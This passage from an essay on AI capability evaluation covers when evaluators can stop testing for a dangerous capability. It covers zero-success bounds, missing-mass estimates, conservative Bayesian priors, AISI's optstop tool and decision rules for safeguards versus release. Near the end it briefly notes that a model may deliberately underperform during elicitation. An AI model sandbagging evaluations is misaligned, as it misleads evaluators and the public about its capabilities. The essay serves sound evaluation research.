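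|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 69 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 984 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 12,417 |

An evaluator who will stop at the first success should use the second or third column, because the last would waste hundreds of attempts.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI evaluation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of looks at the results in advance and tightens the test at each one. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping when the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the computation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed set of questions and uses earlier models' results to choose which question to ask next. If those results predict poorly, the interval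 narrows more slowly but remains valid. In experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate methods.

All this work measures how a model scores under a given protocol, so testers who use a bad prompt can still get an interval as narrow as 0% to 0.1%.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A count of failures leaves out how each attempt failed. An agent that fails 300 times in the same way gives less reason to keep testing than one that fails as often but keeps finding new ways to get partway into a system.

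Missing mass is the total probability of all the outcomes that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on wartime codebreaking, found a simple way to estimate it:

estimated missing mass = number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once / number of observations

Any kind of outcome seen only once was new when it appeared. If such outcomes still make up a large share of the observations, the next observation has a good chance of being a new kind too.

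Software testers use this estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Marcel Böhme proposed the approach in *STADS* (2018), which treats each path through a program as a species and each input as an ecologist's sample. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, by Lee and Böhme, distinguishes residual risk from discovery probability. Residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, and discovery probability is the chance that it reveals anything new. Since a new bug is something new, the residual risk cannot exceed the discovery probability. Testers can therefore stop when their estimate of the discovery probability falls below a threshold. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimate to campaigns that have found no vulnerability.

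An evaluator could sort 300 failed attacks on a test network by the route the agent took and how far it got. If six of the resulting classes contain a single attempt, the estimated chance of something new on the next attempt, called the missing mass, is 6/300, or 2%. A successful break-in would be new, so its estimated chance is at most 2%. This estimate has no confidence level and depends on how the attempts are classed. If broader classes leave only one attempt on its own, the figure falls to 0.3%. If the evaluator records only success or failure, all 300 attempts fall into one class and the estimate is zero, which is misleadingly reassuring. The zero-success bound of 1% is safer for that data. Missing mass is more useful as a warning that a search is still turning up new behaviour than as a bound.

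The estimate of residual risk can also be too low when the search adapts to what it finds. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and modify them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, reports that existing approaches significantly underestimated the residual risk for such fuzzers.

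Evaluators who rewrite a prompt after each near miss also learn as they go. Their failures still bound the average success rate of past attempts, but the next attempt may be more likely to succeed than the average one. Kang and colleagues found the opposite within long cyberattack runs, where later turns achieved less. Evaluators should therefore check for a trend in either direction before applying a rate estimated from past attempts to future ones.

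Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, equal to one minus the discovery probability, contrary to the old maxim that testing can show only their presence. That likelihood is better read as the chance that the next input from the same fuzzer reveals nothing new. If a fuzzer never generates the one password that opens a faulty part of the program, its discovery probability will eventually be near zero even though the fault remains. A low estimate of the discovery probability is therefore a reason for testers to change the starting inputs or the technique, and for evaluators to change the protocol.

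### Using part of a prior

Safety engineers often have only failure-free data, because the systems they assess must fail so rarely that no practical test would produce a failure. They may still know something about the system before testing. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to use that partial knowledge without making up the rest of a prior.

The assessor writes down only the statements about the failure rate that they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many priors fit such a statement. The method updates on the test results and reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors would give (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian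 Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022). These priors form a credal set defined by a few statements rather than by a range around each probability.

In elicitation, the feared event is a success by the model. Suppose an evaluator can defend 90% confidence that the success rate under the protocol is at most 0.1%, and wants to claim that it is at most 1%. The least helpful prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, where failures are slightly less likely than at zero, and the other 10% just above 1%, where failures are as likely as they can be while the claim is false. After n failures, the evaluator's confidence in the claim is at least

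0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

The probability that the claim is true starts at 90% and reaches 95% after 83 failures and 99% after 265. The ordinary bound requires 299 failures to reach 95%, but that 95% describes how often the procedure errs, not the probability that the claim is true. The reduction in failures required comes entirely from the prior statement. If the evaluator can defend only 50% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, reaching 95% takes 326 failures.

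Testing can raise the evaluator's confidence only if there is a gap between the two rates. If the evaluator wants more confidence in the original statement, that the rate is at most 0.1%, the least helpful prior puts the remaining 10% probability just above 0.1%. Failures are then almost equally likely on both sides of 0.1%, and the confidence stays at 90% however long testing continues. Piatti and colleagues found a similar obstacle with near-ignorant priors.

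*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) places the method within robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much conclusions change with their inputs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the worst prior depends on the question, so an evaluator who finds the worst prior for the claim about a 1% rate cannot reuse it to predict the next thousand attempts. As the evaluator adds more statements about the prior, the answer approaches the one a complete prior would give.

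This is the most attractive of these methods for an evaluator with a good record of similar models tested in the same way. But every term in the formula refers to that way of testing. Running 265 trials with one scaffold can support a claim about how often a model succeeds with that scaffold, but not with another.

### Stopping when the score is precise enough

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool that ends parts of an evaluation early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch of trials, the tool calculates a 97% credible interval for the model's score, the range that contains the score with 97% probability under a statistical model of the results. Testing ends when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose, such as five percentage points. It can also end when the interval has almost stopped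 narrowing. The tool applies these stopping rules to repeated runs of one task and to a whole group of tasks.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three types of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, repeated ten times. The evaluation ran in full while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the full and shortened scores on the same data. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, with an average of 81%. The two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. In three of the nine settings, the results were inconclusive on whether the two scores were equivalent, but the pooled analysis found no meaningful difference.

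A precise estimate of a dangerous capability can mislead when the score is close to zero. Under the simple zero-success bound, 59 failures without a success are enough to place the success rate between 0% and 5%, which is narrow enough for a five-point target. Yet a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 59 attempts more than half the time.

The tool therefore applies a stricter stopping rule when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target becomes a one-point target. It also requires stronger evidence that the interval has stopped narrowing. The main experiment never triggered this rule, because even its lowest-scoring setting, an older model on hard mathematics problems, had a success rate of about 5%. This means the savings of 57% to 97% are not evidence about searches for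 rare successes.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately, in an appendix, on synthetic data with 2,000 pass-or-fail trials. In the hardest condition, the simulated model succeeded in 0.65% of trials. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. If each trial had the same 0.65% chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be 46% in 120 trials and 0.3% in 910. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 used most of the remaining trials but improved accuracy little.

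The result is encouraging, but the test started the safeguard at estimated rates below 10%, not the default 1%. The estimate of 2.7% is above the default, so if the tool compares that estimate with the threshold, under the default setting it could have stopped after 120 trials without applying the extra caution. An evaluator looking for rare successes should raise the threshold or, more simply, use the zero-success bound to set a minimum number of attempts.

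The tool also has its own prior, but on scores rather than dangerous capabilities. By default, this prior is centred on a 50% success rate and puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%, which probably helps explain the overestimate after 120 trials. The model also keeps the success rate on each task at or above 0.25%, so its interval cannot support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Pilditch argues that repeated checking does not invalidate a Bayesian interval, because the calculation depends only on the data and the prior. A confidence sequence provides a different guarantee. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a stated probability of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

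The tool does not correct for a computing budget too small to show what an agent can do. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which announces the tool, acknowledges this problem. But the tool can measure the score at a small budget with fewer trials, which could free resources for tests at a larger budget or with another scaffold. This may be its greatest value to an evaluator worried about hidden capabilities.

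### Carrying a bound to another protocol

To turn a bound on one protocol into a bound on another, the evaluator needs an assumption that connects them. Let p_A be the success rate under the protocol the evaluator tested, and p_B the rate under one that an attacker might use. The simplest useful assumption is that, for some known number g,

p_B ≤ g × p_A

After n failures under the tested protocol, p_B is then at most about 3g/n, with 95% confidence. The Project Naptime scaffold, for example, multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one class of software flaw by about 14. If no protocol could improve on the tested one by a larger factor, ruling out a 1% success rate under every protocol would take about 4,250 failures, instead of the 299 needed for the tested protocol alone.

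The assumption is stronger than it looks because it implies that a model with no chance of success under the evaluator's protocol has no chance under any other. This rules out, by definition, any capability the evaluator's protocol cannot reach. If p_A is zero and p_B is 20%, no value of g is large enough. Failures under the tested protocol cannot support the assumption, because they are equally likely whether p_B is zero or 20%.

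Earlier models could provide some evidence. Suppose an evaluator measures both protocols on 59 model-task pairs, and the improvement never exceeds a factor of 15. The zero-success bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar pairs exceed that factor. This applies to a new model only if it resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when later models gain more from larger budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath. The measurements also cannot include pairs for which nobody has yet discovered the better protocol.

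An evaluator can also draw protocols at random from the population that attackers draw from, so that failures under some protocols are evidence about the rest. If 2,000 trials of a single protocol all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 0.15%, but learns nothing about the others. If the evaluator instead runs 59 trials on each of 30 randomly drawn protocols (1,770 trials in total) and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the protocols in the population have a success rate of 5% or more.

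That is a weaker claim about a more important quantity. It still assumes that evaluators sample protocols at random, but they usually choose ones they already know. Skilled attackers look for the best protocol, so they may use even a rare one. The sampled population also excludes any technique invented after the model's release.

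## The rules compared on one case

In the numerical case, a round of elicitation costs 1, strong safeguards cost 20, a missed capability costs 100, and each round has a 0.3 chance of revealing a reachable capability. Depending on the rule, an evaluator who keeps finding nothing should run anywhere from zero to 23 rounds. The table lists each rule's answer. All figures for this case are original calculations.

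| Rule | Inputs besides the losses | Search model | Testing if nothing turns up | Action after stopping | Effect of admitting an unreachable capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior | A prior and a detection rate | Rounds | 1, 5 or 9 rounds (priors of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5) | Release | Fewer rounds, or safeguards if "unreachable" is over a quarter as likely as "absent" |
| Maximin | The possible states | Either | None | Safeguards | No change |
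| Maximin, safeguards only after a find | The states and a detection rate | Rounds | 23 rounds | Release | No testing, then release |
| Maximin, safeguards only after a find | The states | List of ten | All ten methods | Release | No testing, then release |
| Minimax regret | The states and a detection rate | Rounds | 8 rounds | Release | No testing, then safeguards with probability 0.8 |
| Minimax regret, safeguards only after a find | The states and a detection rate | Rounds | 7 rounds | Release | No change |
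| Minimax regret, safeguards only after a find | The states | List of ten | All ten with probability 0.935, otherwise none | Release | No change |
| Gamma-maximin | A range of priors (0.05 to 0.5) and a detection rate | Rounds | 9 rounds | Release | Safeguards at once if a capability, when present, has more than about a 5.5% chance of being unreachable |
| Info-gap | Best estimates (0.2 and 0.3) and a limit of 16 on expected loss | Rounds | 6 rounds | Release | No change, though the plan may then break the limit |
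| Zero-success bound | A success rate to rule out (30%) and a confidence level | Attempts under one protocol | 9 at 95%, 13 at 99% | Not specified | No change, because the bound does not cover it |

Ten failed methods can be stronger evidence than ten failed rounds. If one method on a list of ten must work whenever the capability is present, ten failures prove that it is absent. Ten rounds with a detection rate of 0.3 each would still miss a capability 2.8% of the time. The zero-success bound and gamma-maximin both give nine in the table, but this is a coincidence, since only gamma-maximin depends on the losses.

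### When the losses change

The next table repeats the calculation for a missed capability that is ten times as harmful, for safeguards that impose almost no burden, and for safeguards whose burden is almost as great as the harm they prevent. In every column, the developer can apply safeguards even if it has not found the capability.

| Rule | Original case | Missed capability costs 1,000 | Safeguards cost 1 | Safeguards cost 80 |
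|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 0.05 | 1 round | 8 rounds | Safeguards at once | Release at once |
| Single prior of 0.2 | 5 rounds | 13 rounds | Safeguards at once | 1 round |
| Single prior of 0.5 | 9 rounds | Safeguards at once | Safeguards at once | 5 rounds |
| Maximin | Safeguards at once | Safeguards at once | Safeguards at once | Safeguards at once |
| Minimax regret, capability absent or reachable | 8 rounds | 13 rounds | Safeguards at once | 6 rounds |
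| Minimax regret, capability possibly unreachable | Safeguards with probability 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Gamma-maximin, priors 0.05 to 0.5 | 9 rounds | Safeguards at once | Safeguards at once | 5 rounds |
| Info-gap, limit of 16 | 6 rounds | No plan meets the limit | Safeguards at once | No plan meets the limit |
| Zero-success bound, 30% at 95% confidence | 9 attempts | 9 attempts | 9 attempts | 9 attempts |

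A more harmful capability calls for more testing at low priors and under minimax regret, which extends the search from 8 rounds to 13. But at a prior of 0.5, the best testing plan now has an expected loss of 21.3, so the evaluator does better to use safeguards, which have a loss of 20. The prior above which safeguards beat testing falls from about 0.65 to 0.39.

When safeguards cost no more than a round, testing saves nothing. When they cost 80, a find saves only 20, so most searches get shorter. Under maximin, the developer still adopts safeguards, because 80 is less than 100. If the developer requires a find before adopting them, the maximin search grows to 83 rounds, although the last 73 lower the worst-case loss by less than half a unit.

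Which rules require more testing therefore depends on the inputs. Gamma-maximin requires one more round than minimax regret in the original case, one fewer when safeguards cost 80, and no rounds when a miss costs 1,000. The detection rate matters as much. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.3, an evaluator using gamma-maximin applies safeguards at once, while one using minimax regret runs 11 rounds. Allowing for a capability that elicitation cannot reach has a larger effect than any of these changes, because it can end testing under rules that otherwise require a lot of it.

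### When the list of methods is too long

If the developer applies safeguards only after the capability is found, a minimax-regret evaluator will search a list of up to about 160 equal-cost methods. If there is also the option of assuming the capability is present, the limit is 17 methods.

Suppose the evaluator works through all n methods in random order with probability x, and otherwise releases the model untested. Somebody who knew the capability was present would apply safeguards at once, so the average regrets are

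x × n if the capability is absent

80 × (1 − x) + x × (n + 1)/2 if one method would reveal it

They are equal when x = 160/(n + 159), which gives a largest regret of 160n/(n + 159). This is 9.5 for ten methods, 15.5 for 17 and 16.3 for 18. Applying safeguards with probability 0.8 and never testing has a largest regret of 16 for any number of methods. Elicitation alone therefore has a higher largest regret than this rule when there are 18 or more methods.

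Mixing the two does not rescue elicitation. Let the evaluator search with probability x, apply safeguards at once with some other probability, and release the model otherwise. Four fifths of the regret in the absent state plus one fifth of the regret in the present state comes to

16 + x × (0.9n − 15.9)

The largest regret is at least this average. The bracketed term is negative for up to 17 methods and positive for 18 or more, so with 18 or more methods, any searching raises this lower bound above 16.

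The decision depends mostly on how the cost of searching the whole list compares with the cost of safeguards. Making a missed capability ten times as harmful raises the longest list worth searching only from 17 methods to 19. An evaluator who refuses to randomise would search any list costing less than 20. The calculation assumes that the evaluator has no idea which method to try first, so evidence about that would make longer lists worth searching.

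### The prior behind each rule

A Bayesian can object that none of this avoids a prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald's complete class results show that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule under some prior, or a limit of such rules. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) allows priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which extends the connection to problems where ordinary priors are not enough.

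In the numerical case, each plan can be matched to the priors that would justify it.

| Plan | Rule that led to it | Priors under which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 rounds | Info-gap | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Up to 7 rounds | Minimax regret, safeguards only after a find | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Up to 8 rounds | Minimax regret | 0.35 to 0.43 |
| Up to 9 rounds | Gamma-maximin | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| Up to 23 rounds | Maximin, safeguards only after a find | 0.991 to 0.994 |
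| Safeguards at once | Maximin | Above about 0.65 |

So an evaluator who runs eight rounds to limit regret acts as if the capability has roughly a 40% chance of being present. Worse, the losses determine that figure. If the loss from a missed capability is 1,000, the minimax-regret plan is 13 rounds, which matches a prior between 0.20 and 0.26 for the same model.

On this view, a robust rule contains a hidden prior that depends on costs, and the single-method problem is the clearest example. Auster and Che find that the least favourable prior in that problem is c/u, the cost of trying the method divided by the value of a find, which is 1/80 in the numerical case. If engineers' time became eight times as expensive, it would be 1/10. Adusumilli finds a least favourable prior for experiments that has only two possible values for the treatments' effects, and these also change with the cost of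 sampling. Hardly anyone would hold either prior as an actual belief.

The best reply is that the evaluator only has to defend the guarantee that, with eight rounds, the average regret is at most 8 whether the capability is absent or reachable. That guarantee depends on the losses, the detection rate and the list of states, but not on how likely each state is, so the evaluator never has to defend this prior as a belief. The implied prior also doesn't explain the choice by itself. At 1/80, trying the method and skipping it have the same expected loss, so a Bayesian with that prior could skip it every time. The regret-minimising evaluator tries it with probability 0.9875, because always trying it or always skipping it would make the largest possible regret higher.

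In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) make the broader case for doing without a prior. They imagine a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that may soon have nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and 90% would lead to a different decision from 20%. Gilboa et al. think nobody can defend "such a weighty choice on the basis of an arbitrary probability". Savage's axioms do not help, since they require beliefs to be consistent but not to fit the evidence. For example, someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them.

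Gilboa and colleagues see two usual ways to decide without a justified prior: follow a default unless there is good reason to depart from it, or plan for the worst case. They concede that neither is perfectly rational. Defaults favour the status quo, and worst-case planning violates Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which a choice between two options must not depend on any state where both give the same result.

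This seems right about what an evaluator can honestly claim, but the Bayesian translation is still worth doing. It shows that 23 rounds make sense only for someone at least 99% sure the capability is there. A board that sees this has good reason to question the plan, or to ask why someone that sure would not simply apply safeguards.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's. Under every prior from 0.05 to 0.5, running nine rounds is better than immediate safeguards, and running one round is better than untested release. Preferring nine rounds to one is a matter of caution, because one round is better at 0.05. An evaluator could report these two kinds of conclusion separately to show how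 much of a decision rests on caution.

### Keeping a doubtful prior

An evaluator who accepts the Bayesian objection can use a hierarchical prior, which is a probability distribution over priors, instead of picking one number. For a single decision about one model, only its average matters, so equal weights on 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 again give 0.25 and six rounds. A hierarchical prior is more useful for a series of models. If ten similar models all turn out to lack the capability, the average falls to 0.073, and two rounds are enough for the next one. But evaluators can learn that those ten lacked the capability only if they had tests that could have elicited it.

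*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) takes a middle course. The decision-maker assigns a weight to each prior in a set and multiplies that prior's regret by it. In the numerical case, minimax regret across the range of priors led to six rounds, and halving the weight on 0.5 reduces this to five. As evidence arrives, priors that made the results less likely lose weight. After five empty rounds, the prior of 0.5 has about 61% of its original weight relative to 0.05. A prior under which the capability is always unreachable loses no weight, since it made empty rounds certain.

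In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator calculates the best plan under many priors and reports where it changes, without having to choose one prior. For priors below 1/24, the best plan is to release the model untested. Between 1/24 and about 0.65, it is to test and then release, and above that, it is to apply safeguards at once. A board that cannot choose between priors of 0.1 and 0.4 can still agree to test, but not on how long to test.

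*Estimation Under Ambiguity* gives a formal version, which builds a set of priors around a benchmark and, after seeing the data, finds the decision with the best worst case across that set. It also explains that the method matters most when data cannot settle the question, because the prior's influence then doesn't fade as more data arrive. This applies to the odds of "unreachable" against "absent", which empty rounds never change.

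Doubt about the detection rate needs separate treatment. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish doubt about the prior from doubt about the model that links each state to the data, which for an evaluator includes the detection rate. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, shows that, in one framework, a decision-maker with both doubts should still look for the least favourable prior, but with a loss that grows exponentially, which gives large losses disproportionate weight. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) softens the worst case by penalising departures from the baseline model, so far-fetched errors matter less. Under either approach, the evaluator must decide how much to distrust the model, and empty rounds alone are a poor guide to that.

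### Is avoiding ambiguity a mistake?

Gamma-maximin faces a separate objection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the preferences Ellsberg described are not a rational response to missing information. Theorists who accept these preferences must also accept behaviour that most economists would call "absurd or irrational".

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008 draft) includes an example about sunk costs, translated here to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Before a ball is drawn, someone can pay for an extra prize that they win if it is yellow. They then learn that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black. The payment no longer matters, yet a person who has Ellsberg's preferences and keeps to their original plan bets on red if they did not pay and on black if they did.

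Another example is aversion to information. The evaluator would accept a loss of up to 8.8 to avoid seeing an ambiguous probe's reading. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that a set of priors is not a belief in the ordinary sense, because people who use one must either change the set for reasons other than evidence or expect to reverse their plans.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these oddities are trade-offs. A theory of choice can do any two of the following but not all three: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make each choice depend only on what can still happen, and guarantee that people keep to their plans. He argues that information keeps its value under ambiguity, and that apparent aversion to information is a wish for commitment. The probe fits his account well, because an evaluator who can commit to the original five rounds loses nothing by seeing the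 reading. The loss of 8.8 therefore comes from being unable to commit.

Siniscalchi adds that critics who dislike these trade-offs are expressing their own preferences. This defence is weaker for an evaluator than for a private gambler, because the public bears much of the loss and can reasonably ask for a justification beyond the evaluator's preferences.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the standard theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices, but thinks ambiguity still calls for something other than a single prior. He adapts Pascal's wager. With one possible god, a religious life yields 9 if the god exists and −1 if not, while a secular life yields −10 if the god exists and 0 if not. He then supposes there are m possible jealous gods, with equal evidence for each, and that following the wrong one yields −11. If one of the gods exists, choosing a faith at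 random yields −11 + 20/m on average. With more than 20 faiths, this is worse than the −10 from a secular life. A secular life is also better if there is no god.

Someone who nevertheless picks one faith acts as if its god had at least a 5% chance of existing and the others less, although the evidence is the same for all. Nehring concludes that robust choice must depend on which options are available. If he is right, minimax regret isn't flawed just because a long list of methods discourages searching or a new option can reverse a choice between two others. Even so, letting a developer write the list is still dangerous.

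Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection is weaker against elicitation than it first appears. In their draft, they explicitly set aside minimax regret and theories in which some options cannot be ranked. The nine-round gamma-maximin plan also avoids the sunk-cost problem, because its worst case is the same at every step and the calculation ignores past spending. Their explanation of Ellsberg's choices partly supports caution here. They suggest that people learn to distrust unknown odds because opponents often manipulate them, and then wrongly apply the lesson to an urn that nobody has rigged. In elicitation, however, the odds can be rigged, because a model may deliberately underperform and a developer may choose which results to show.

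### Choosing a rule and keeping to it

The following procedure is an original proposal. It starts from the written list of possibilities described earlier.

1. Find out whether the developer will apply strong safeguards without a find, and at what cost. If it will, compare that cost with the cost of the whole list of methods. If it won't, do not read "no testing, then release" as evidence of safety.

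2. Ask whether anyone can defend a limit on the chance of an unreachable capability, or on the harm it could do. If nobody can, apply safeguards. Maximin, minimax regret without randomising, and gamma-maximin all lead there.

3. Choose the rule that fits the evidence. A good record of similar models supports a single prior with a sensitivity analysis. If the evaluator can defend only an upper limit on the prior, use gamma-maximin. If even that is too much to claim but the detection rate is well supported, use minimax regret. Use info-gap theory to check how much error a chosen plan tolerates, and publish a zero-success bound with the results.

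4. Translate the plan into the priors that would justify it. If nobody involved finds them remotely plausible, go back to the losses and the options.

5. Register the plan before testing, including the states, the losses, the available actions, the maximum number of rounds and what happens if all of them are empty. Auster and Che assume this kind of commitment in their main results. Empty rounds should not remove a state from the record. Manski points out that sample data ordinarily do not shrink the set of possible states, except when they could not have occurred in one of them.

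6. Name the findings that would reopen the search, and work out the response to each in advance. Any other reason for changing the plan should wait for the next model.

Suppose an evaluator has used gamma-maximin with an upper prior of 0.5 and has finished nine empty rounds. The highest remaining probability of a hidden capability is 0.039, and the plan is to release the model. The table lists some findings that could reopen the decision.

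| Finding | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on planted capabilities put the detection rate at 0.2, not 0.3 | The highest remaining probability rises to 0.12 | Run up to four more rounds |
| A new scaffold can reach capabilities that the old methods could not, which the evaluator had given at most a 5% chance if the capability was present | The highest remaining probability, counting those capabilities, is 0.08 | Run up to two rounds with the new scaffold, if its detection rate is 0.3 |
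| A missed capability would do ten times as much harm | Immediate release now has an expected loss of up to 39 | Run up to seven more rounds |
| The cost of safeguards falls from 20 to 2 | Safeguards now cost less than the expected loss from release, which is up to 3.9 | Apply safeguards without further testing |
| Somebody outside elicits the capability | Its presence is certain | Apply safeguards at once |

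If the evaluator had known about the tenfold harm before testing, they would have applied safeguards at once under gamma-maximin. After nine rounds that found nothing, more testing is the better choice, because the evaluator has already run those rounds and their results have made the capability much less likely.
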